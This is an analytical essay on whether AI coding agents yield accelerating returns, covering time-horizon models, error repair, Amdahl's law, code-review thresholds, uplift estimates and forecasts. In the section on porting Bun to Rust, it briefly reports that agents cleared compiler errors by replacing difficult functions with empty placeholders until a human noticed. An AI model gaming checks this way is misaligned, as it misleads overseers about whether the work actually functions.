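Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

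The model also predicts the horizon at higher success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 METR measured. Its 99% horizon would have been less than a minute. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they were then, agents would take about four years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length.

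In economics, Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on the same multiplication. The O-ring was the seal whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger while its thousands of other components were in order, as *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development* (2013) recounts. Leaving capital aside, a firm whose product requires n tasks has expected output

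Y = B · n · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is the output per task if nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. With ten tasks and every q at 0.90, the firm gets 35% of the possible value. At 0.95 it gets 60%, and at 0.99 it gets 90%.

In the O-ring function, unlike the step formula, the value of a good worker depends on how good the others are. Raising one worker from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 3.5 percentage points of the possible value if the other nine are at 0.90, but 8 points if they are at 0.99. In Kremer's model, firms therefore match skilled workers with each other. By the same logic, a more reliable coding agent is worth most to a team whose reviews, tests and releases are already reliable.

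Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job to Kremer's, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one and returns to skill diminish. Coding can resemble either kind. If a reliable test picks out the correct attempt, a model that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of success in two independent attempts, so a cheap model run twice may rival a better one run once.

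### Errors that depend on each other

Self-conditioning is one reason to doubt that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues looked for it outside their own task by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the agent repeated or built on an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These judgements are subjective, but if they are right, the risk of failure rises as a task goes on.

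Ord came to the opposite conclusion. In February 2026 he withdrew the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve fitted METR's data better. The curve has one extra parameter, k:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, an agent facing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% under a constant risk. But its 99% horizon shrinks to less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, that is about 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant risk. Ord regards all estimates of 99% horizons as deeply uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data about as well and gives a value 20 times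 longer.

Halving the risk of failure throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k). That factor is 2 when the risk is constant, 3.2 when k is 0.6, meaning the risk falls as the task goes on, and only 1.4 when k is 2, meaning it rises. The case for accelerating returns is therefore stronger if the risk falls during a task and weaker if it rises.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a time-horizon curve cannot establish that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of eight hours, and the risk is constant within each task. Average success is then 55% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, success on four-hour tasks would be 55% squared, or about 30%. The risk therefore seems to fall with length, but only because most of the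 successes on longer tasks come from the easier half.

Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a task shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any model. In the older data, runs from separate batches suggested a rising risk for all five frontier models. In the newer data, the middle estimate for frontier models implies that halving the risk would make the horizon about 1.4 times as long.

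That estimate depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. Long tasks may be harder per minute. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the evidence of a rising risk disappeared for all ten frontier models in the newer data. It is still unclear whether the risk rises or falls during a task, and therefore how much each halving of the error rate lengthens the tasks a model can finish.

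Missing skills are another source of dependence. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which repeated runs on a METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore comes from the task rather than from bad luck, and making a model more careful won't give it the skills it lacks. Suppose a model slips on 1% of steps, and another 1% require something it cannot do. Cutting the slips tenfold lengthens the job it completes half the time from 34 steps to 63. Without the impossible steps, the same cut would lengthen it from 69 steps to 693.

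### What a longer task is worth

Since employers pay for time, Sinha and colleagues suggest judging a model's value by the length of task it can complete. But employers can divide a long job into short ones. Suppose a project takes 160 hours of human work, an agent reliably completes pieces of a certain length, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each piece. One-hour pieces need 40 hours of checking, two-hour pieces 20, four-hour pieces 10 and eight-hour pieces 5. Each doubling of the length saves half as much checking as the one before. For work that divides neatly, increases in task length therefore bring diminishing returns, even if the length grows exponentially.

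The result changes if the work can't be split into separate parts. An engineer may have to understand half the system before she can specify a piece of it, or she may be able to judge the pieces only once they run together. In those cases, an agent that can complete only a quarter of the project may save her almost no work, and the value comes when it can complete the whole project.

### Noticing and repairing errors

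Programmers make mistakes all day and still finish large projects, because they notice most of them and fix them. To include this in the formula, let e be the share of steps that go wrong and r the share of those errors that the agent repairs. Only unrepaired errors ruin the job, so the length completed half the time becomes

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − r)) ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − r))

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, it can finish a 69-step task half the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it can finish a task of about 690 steps half the time, and if it repairs 99%, about 6,900 steps. The rate of unrepaired errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors left unrepaired, so a new model that halves both can do tasks four times as long with the same chance of success.

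Repair can also make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. Suppose every model gets 1% of steps wrong, and five successive models repair 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their errors. The first four have horizons of 69, 92, 138 and 277 steps, and the fifth has no limit. Each model multiplies the horizon by more than the last one did. If each model instead leaves half as many errors unrepaired as its predecessor, the horizon doubles every time, which is exponential growth. The faster growth requires the repaired share to approach 100% at a steady pace, like the 25 percentage points per model in the first example.

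Errors that the agent can't detect limit the length of the tasks it can finish. If 5 errors in 100 don't show up in the tests or the output, the agent in this example can't get beyond about 1,390 steps, even if it fixes every error it finds.

Repairs also take work. If every error adds m extra steps, and those steps fail at the same rate e, each planned step takes 1/(1 − em) steps in total. With ten steps per repair and a 9% error rate, the agent does ten steps of work for each step of progress. At 5% it does two, and at 2% it does 1.25. At 10% or more it never finishes, because it creates problems at least as fast as it solves them. A small gain in accuracy near that threshold can turn an agent that never finishes into a useful one, and further gains then save less and less work.

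### Large tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt claimed in 2026 that horizons were already growing faster than exponentially for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require many new ideas. He made the claim in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An agent can write a test suite for such a task and then keep improving its program against the tests. It may make poor decisions, but each round of tests gives it another chance to correct them.

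Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, given a good harness and a budget similar to the cost of a human doing the work. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had previously expected about four times. He predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of the year. He expected the horizon at 90% reliability to be hours or days.

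The gap between those two predictions is far larger than a constant risk of failure would produce. Even the ratio of one working year to one working day is about 250, while Ord's half-life model gives 7. A mixture of tasks could explain the difference. Suppose that in 70% of tasks the agent can repair almost anything, but in the other 30% it soon meets a problem that it can't detect or solve. The success rate then drops quickly to about 70% and stays there for a very long time, so the 90% horizon is short and the 50% horizon is extremely long. The long horizon benefits users who can throw away failed projects much more than those who need nine projects in ten to succeed.

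Greenblatt's evidence includes two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two on instructions, and his agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The agents chose poor priorities and tended to stop too early, so he had to prompt them to continue.

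Greenblatt does not name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates of their size. The estimates are also better evidence that the horizon is long than that it is growing faster than exponentially. Showing faster growth would require a series of measurements with shrinking doubling times. He infers it largely from the repair mechanism and from how far the results exceeded his expectations. The mechanism is plausible, but he may have seen a class of tasks on which models are much better while their horizon still doubles at the usual rate.

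He also says the claim doesn't extend to most AI research, because experiments are expensive to check or require judgement about what to try. On one hard research task, his agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. He adds that models' taste, which limits the quality of their code, is improving more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

### The port of Bun

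The port of Bun from Zig to Rust is a well-documented example of such a task. Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Forgetting to free memory, or freeing it twice, caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

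He first spent three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked in parallel. One agent wrote each piece, two others checked it for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At list prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000.

None of the first draft worked. Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every 50 lines of the later codebase. If each of those errors had been fatal, the step-success formula would give a half-success length of about 34 lines. But the compiler listed every error and its location, so the agents could work through them. They then did the same with the failing tests, and in the two days after the first full run, the number of test files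 with failures fell from 972 to 23.

The existing tests made this possible because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. They also held the agents to a standard that the agents hadn't chosen. At one point, the agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. The compiler accepts such code, but a test that needs the function's result fails. Sumner noticed the placeholders and changed the instructions, and he reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests in the finished port.

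He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the process himself when it went wrong, so the port is not evidence that an agent could have done the whole job alone.

The tests also missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, against 128 old bugs that the new version of Bun fixes. In one regression, the agents translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost the same, but Rust removes that check, and any code inside it, from the version that users receive. The check contained a call that Bun needed to refresh web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' debug builds and sometimes broke for users.

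A team that builds a new product has no old program to compare it with and no tests from before the agents started. The team can ask an agent to write the tests, as Greenblatt did, but if the agent has misunderstood what users want, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. The agent can then pass them all without finding the mistake.

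## Bottlenecks and the share of the work that is automated

Sumner still had to plan and supervise the port of Bun. On most projects, people also decide what to build, talk to users, review changes and handle releases. An agent that can finish longer coding tasks saves little time overall if this other work takes as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the speed-up on that share. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

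S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 75 hours. At ten times the original coding speed it takes 55 hours, and at fifty times, 51 hours. Even instant coding would leave the other 50 hours, so the overall speedup, S, never exceeds 2. With coding's share of the original work, f, fixed at 50%, improvements in coding speed bring diminishing returns.

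If AI does its share of the work, f, almost instantly, the overall speedup is S = 1/(1 − f). The same law then gives accelerating returns as better models increase f. Raising f from 50% to 55% takes S from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes S from 10 to 20. The dispute is therefore about whether better models increase the share of work that AI does or only speed up the share it already does.

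The value of automating more of the work also depends on how much software the company wants. On a single 100-hour project, raising f by five percentage points saves five hours, whatever the starting share. Raising f from 90% to 95% doubles S because the same staff can complete twice as many projects. That helps only a company that has that many projects worth doing.

Dubach (2026) uses Amdahl's law to argue that the gains are small. He puts writing code at 25–35% of software development and concludes that doubling coding speed improves the whole process by at most 15–25%. The formula gives 14–21% for a doubling, and 33–54% if coding took no time at all. These limits hold only if agents only write code.

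Agents already do more than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little guidance. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. On the company's most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that f is growing. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that part of the work could keep f well below 100%.

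The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to f, because f is a share of the time that the old work used to take, while today's code includes code that nobody would have written by hand. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that doesn't justify putting f = 0.8 into the formula, which would give a speed-up of up to 5. A post from Redwood Research put the gain in engineers' productivity below 2x even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate lots of code with very little value. A reader objected that developers are still responsible for the quality of what they submit, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than 4x.

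### When checking stops paying

Code review is one of the tasks that can delay all the others. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff began to produce more code. A better model can speed up review, but the company saves more if it can skip review altogether.

Suppose reviewing a change takes one hour, and cleaning up a flaw in an unreviewed change takes 50 hours. If a share p of changes are flawed, skipping review leads to an average of 50p hours of cleanup per change. Review stops saving time once p falls below 1/50, or 2%.

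| Flawed changes | Cheaper policy | Hours per change | Changes per 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Review | 1 | 40 |
| 5% | Review | 1 | 40 |
| 2% | Either | 1 | 40 |
| 1% | No review | 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.5% | No review | 0.25 | 160 |

In this example, cutting the flaw rate from 10% to 2% saves no labour, because someone still reads every change. The next percentage point saves half an hour per change and doubles the number of changes one engineer can handle. Returns per percentage point therefore start at zero and jump at the threshold. The total saving cannot exceed the hour that review used to take.

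The example assumes that the reviewer catches every flaw and that fixing a flaw found in review takes no time. If such fixes take an hour or two, the earlier gains save some labour as well. If the reviewer misses some flaws, review is worth less and the company can stop sooner. With c hours per review, a cost of L hours per unreviewed flaw and a share d of flaws caught, the threshold is

p = c / (d·L)

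A reviewer who catches only half the flaws raises it from 2% to 4%.

Automated review can help an agent reach the threshold. Anthropic applied its automated reviewer to past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai. If such a tool removed a third of an agent's flaws, it would cut a 3% flaw rate to 2%. Bugs are probably easier to find after an incident than before it, though, because the analysts know which changes to look at.

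Real flaws also vary widely in how much time they waste. If a mistake on an internal dashboard wastes 5 hours, review stops saving time once the flaw rate falls to 20%. If a mistake in a payment system wastes 5,000 hours, the flaw rate has to fall to 0.02%. A company would stop reviewing one kind of change after another, so the gain would be spread over a wide range of capability instead of coming in a single jump. The value left near the top then depends on how much of the company's work is work where mistakes are as serious as in the payment system.

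The company also has to know the flaw rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, someone has to check about 150 changes and find no flaws. To be equally confident that it is below 0.02%, they have to check about 15,000. The count starts again with a new model or a new kind of work. The company could therefore start saving labour well after the improvement that justifies it, or never, for code where a single mistake would be disastrous.

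### Eight times as much code

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done, based on the company's code output. He started from Anthropic's figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa was trying to find the researcher uplift, the factor by which researchers would have to speed up at everything to achieve the same gain without AI.

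He assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on other work, such as thinking, planning and discussion. In the simplest version,

Y = (code)^β · (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is

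U = M^β = √8 ≈ 2.83

The uplift depends heavily on the exponent. With Dubach's 25–35% for coding, the same formula gives an uplift of only 1.7 to 2.1, though his figure describes software development in general, not research at an AI company.

An uplift of 2.83 exceeds the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when half the time is spent coding. Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, even infinitely fast coding could only double Anthropic's total code, because the staff could do at most twice as much of the other work. They produced eight times as much code, so they must have written more code relative to other work. For example, a researcher might build and test five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build. Kwa's model counts that extra code as useful.

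How useful depends on how well code can stand in for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the two are like left and right shoes, and one is useless without the other. At high values, more of one can largely make up for less of the other. If g is the speed-up for each hour of coding, the general formula is

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes the simpler version above. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but one can calculate it from M = 8 and a value of σ if researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

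| σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up per hour. If code is a good substitute, they spend almost all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa shows that the effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e² (about 7.4), as it is here at 8. He also thinks values of σ below 0.5 are implausible, because they would mean that Anthropic's researchers code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

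The cancellation is much weaker at higher levels of output. With M = 50, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 7.1 if it is 1 and 13.5 if it is 2. At σ = 0.5, the uplift stays below 4 however fast coding becomes, while at σ = 2 it rises linearly with g. Kwa's result is therefore a fairly stable estimate of the uplift in mid-2026, provided that the extra code is as good as the old. It doesn't show whether the next gains in coding speed will be worth more or less than the last ones, because that depends on σ.

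### Longer, less useful and riskier code

Kwa then drops the assumption that all code is alike. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and a line of low-stakes code tends to be worth less. He assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, and that neither kind substitutes well for the other. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, producing eight times as much code implies that they now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code about 2.8 times as fast. Most of the additional lines are low-stakes, and the uplift falls to 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the low-stakes shares that Kwa considers plausible (30–90%).

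AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. Adding the correction for high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the amount of code by more than about 2x, because much of the growth came when AI was already writing most of the code and, from what he hears, the newer models were not much wordier. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters.

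The correction for low-value code is harder to estimate. At METR, Kwa has seen people build an interactive map of a project's tasks, or redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. AI might speed up such work more than 20-fold, but the work may be only 5–20% as valuable as ordinary code. Kwa argues that its value has a lower limit. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and a sensible researcher spends an hour on it, the result must be worth at least an hour of her usual coding. The task would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of her usual coding. The argument fails if people choose tasks for other reasons, and Kwa concedes that they may simply find coding with AI more fun.

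Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objects that the corrections for code length and low-value code multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x for coding agents alone. Any help with other work would raise the uplift. For example, a 1.3x speed-up in that work raises the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. All these figures depend on judgements about code that nobody outside Anthropic has read, so a range of about 1.6 to 3 is more credible than any single value.

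### Extending the uplift trend

Kwa estimates the uplift at one point in time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used estimates of how the uplift grows to predict the Automated Coder milestone, when AI coders matter more to a company than human coders. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but it was unclear what horizon the milestone requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

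The simplest version of the new model has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts coding uplift at AI companies at 2x. He assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder arrives at about 20x. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect. With U₀ for today's uplift, U* for the uplift at the milestone and D for the doubling time, the wait is

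T = D · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives quite different dates.

| Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
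| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Better evidence on how fast uplift grows would help more than a precise figure for its present level. If (uplift − 1) takes twice as long to double, the whole wait doubles, whereas if today's value is half as large, the wait grows by only one doubling time.

The model assumes accelerating returns from the start. AI Futures puts current growth in the ECI at 15 points a year, or about 6 points every 5 months. From an uplift of 2x, the first 6 points add 1, the next 6 add 2, and the 6 after that add 4. If every 6 points added only 1, reaching 20x would take 18 steps, or seven and a half years.

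The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in 7 months, so (uplift − 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, a doubling time of about 2 months. AI Futures lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was ahead of the long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because colleagues whose judgement he respects thought growth was slower. The two surveys also aren't very comparable, because the 1.25x was the median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4x was the geometric mean from a later survey.

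Kokotajlo expects staff to overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has been growing. The bias may well have grown. As AI improves, people take on more tasks that it does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped, which inflates their estimates of the time saved. If the true uplift in the second survey was 2x rather than 4x, (uplift − 1) doubled only twice in those 7 months, and the same adjustment for Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about 6 months. The simple model would then predict the Automated Coder about five months later.

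AI Futures reached similar dates with its older time-horizon method and with a third method based on AI companies' revenue, and finds this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence because the forecasters set the inputs to all three methods themselves. They say they mostly avoided looking at the results as they set them, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased. Their forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

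### The hardest tasks to automate

The full version of AI Futures' model comes closer to Amdahl's law. It combines the work of human engineers and AI agents. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as capability improves. The curve's upper limit is slightly above 100%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. If the limit were exactly 100%, humans would always be better at some important coding task, which AI Futures considers unrealistic. In this model, (uplift − 1) grows roughly exponentially when capability is far from the Automated Coder level, and its doubling time shrinks as capability nears that level.

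Another parameter determines whether the hardest tasks form a long tail, meaning that AI needs far more capability for the last few tasks than for most of the others. In the simple case where AI does its share instantly, suppose humans still do half the work and each equal step in capability removes half of what is left. The human share goes from 50% to 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and the speed-up from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. With a long tail, each step removes a smaller part of the remainder. If the steps remove a half, then a third, then a quarter, the human share goes from 50% to 25%, 16.7% and 12.5%, and the speed-up from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. The speed-up now grows in a straight line, and with an even longer tail each step would add less than the one before. The automated share grows in all these cases, so a growing share is not enough for accelerating returns. Returns can still accelerate when the proportion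 removed falls from step to step, but only if it falls more slowly than in the straight-line example. If the steps remove 50%, 40% and 33% of the remainder, for instance, the speed-up goes from 2 to 4, 6.7 and 10.

A reader of AI Futures' post objected that a large speed-up for human engineers is not evidence that a company can do without them. By Amdahl's law, a company in which AI does 95% of the work instantly is 20 times as fast as before, but if nobody else can do the last 5%, it ships nothing once the engineers leave. The reader wanted evidence of AI coding independently to count for far more than evidence of speed-ups. This is a good objection to using 20x as the simple model's threshold. The full model requires AI to be able to do every coding task, and its median uplift at that point is 32x. But AI Futures assumes that the curve reaches that point and hasn't observed it doing so.

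Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggests that the tail could be long. If companies need agents with sound judgement and trustworthy values as well as technical skill, and judgement and values improve more slowly, the uplift trend could slow down. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown factors like this.

### What trials and surveys have found

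The best controlled measurements of coding uplift are far below 2x. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second trial, which started that August, METR (2026) studied 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, a speed-up of about 1.2x. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, a speed-up of about 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and the interval for the returning developers extends to a 1.6x speed-up.

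METR considers these figures a likely lower bound. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

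The bias from withheld tasks depends on how much of a developer's work they make up. Suppose a new developer gets a speed-up of 1.04x on the tasks she submits and 10x on those she withholds. If the withheld tasks would have taken 30% of her time without AI, her overall speed-up is 1.4x. It would reach 2x only if they would have taken more than half of that time. Withheld tasks alone are therefore unlikely to hide a 2x speed-up for a typical participant. The trial has no data on the developers who refused to take part, and they may have gained the most. It also mostly predates the models of 2026 and did not cover engineers at AI companies. Its figures are weak evidence against a 2x speed-up at Anthropic in August 2026, but a good reason to distrust higher figures based only on self-reports.

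Such reports can be unreliable. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers that spring. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question's wording.

METR expected a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Redoing the whole week's work without AI would take 3.9 weeks, so she could truthfully report a 3.9x speed-up even if hardly anyone needs the website. Returns to improvements in AI can therefore seem to accelerate when they are measured by speed, even if the value of the work is rising much more slowly.

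The value estimates may be too high as well. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see finished work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent people with unusual views about AI. In a November 2025 thread that wunan reposted on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that the self-reports in Anthropic's surveys, which then had a median of 2x, were inflated too.

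The workers in METR's survey also expected much slower growth than AI Futures does. Their median answers to the same value question were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Over the first year, (uplift − 1) rose from 0.3 to 1, a doubling time of about 7 months. Their forecast for the second year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. If (uplift − 1) doubled every 5 months from March 2026, uplift would be more than 6x a year later. The workers may be poor at predicting how much better models will help them, and few of them work at leading AI companies. But their estimates for the past year fit slower growth than Kokotajlo assumes, and a 7-month doubling time would move his date from May 2028 to early 2029.

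### Anthropic's pace of progress

Anthropic's assessments of its overall pace are another check on high estimates of uplift. In March 2026, the median respondent in an internal poll of 130 research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. But in July Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in September it said it had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. It added that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

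Kwa reconciles his estimate with the lack of a doubling by noting that AI progress also depends on computing power. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research scales with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If compute is unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace by only 1.77, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Each doubling of researcher uplift multiplies the pace by only 1.46, so accelerating returns in coding could be considerably weaker when measured by the pace of AI progress.

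Anthropic may not be far below its threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on the company's version of the ECI rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5. The models' scores followed a straight line until Mythos Preview, so the estimate depends heavily on that one model. METR's October assessment, which attributed most of the acceleration to AI, put the ratio at 1.9.

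On Greenblatt's formula, a 1.9-fold increase in pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.2 if AI's help to researchers caused all of it. That is close to Kwa's range but far below the 12-fold productivity gain that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported in October, which would imply an almost fourfold increase in pace. Those users may overestimate their gains, or they may be a small group whose extra output waits on other people's decisions. In a description from April that Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgement, which supports the second explanation to some extent.

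## Whether later gains go into better design and fewer bugs

To estimate Anthropic's uplift, Kwa first assumed that a line of AI-written code is as good as a line from before 2025. If AI-written code is worse, models can still improve in ways that don't show up in the number of lines or finished tasks. Their code would work about as often as it does now, but it would be better designed and have fewer hidden bugs. This kind of improvement is part of the case for accelerating returns, because it would also make later work on the same software easier.

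### The premises and who holds them

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models well below the frontier already write code that works.
2. What better models can still improve is mostly design and rare bugs.
3. Bad design and hidden bugs raise the cost of every later change to the same codebase.
4. An improvement in design or reliability is therefore worth more than an equal earlier improvement that only made more code work.

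Different people defend different parts of this view. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The models he was describing are now about a year old. In *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*, the AI critic Marcus argues that code that compiles and passes its tests may still be incorrect, insecure or badly structured.

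One of Marcus's readers, the chief architect of an open-source messaging program, said the agent still tended to duplicate code it could have reused and rarely got a change right on the first or second try. By correcting it constantly, much as one would a junior developer, the architect produced two or three times as much code without any loss of quality. A model that didn't need these corrections would save the architect a lot of work, but the architect doubts that one will arrive soon, because each recent model seems to improve less than the one before. Someone can therefore accept that good design is very valuable and still expect little from the next few models.

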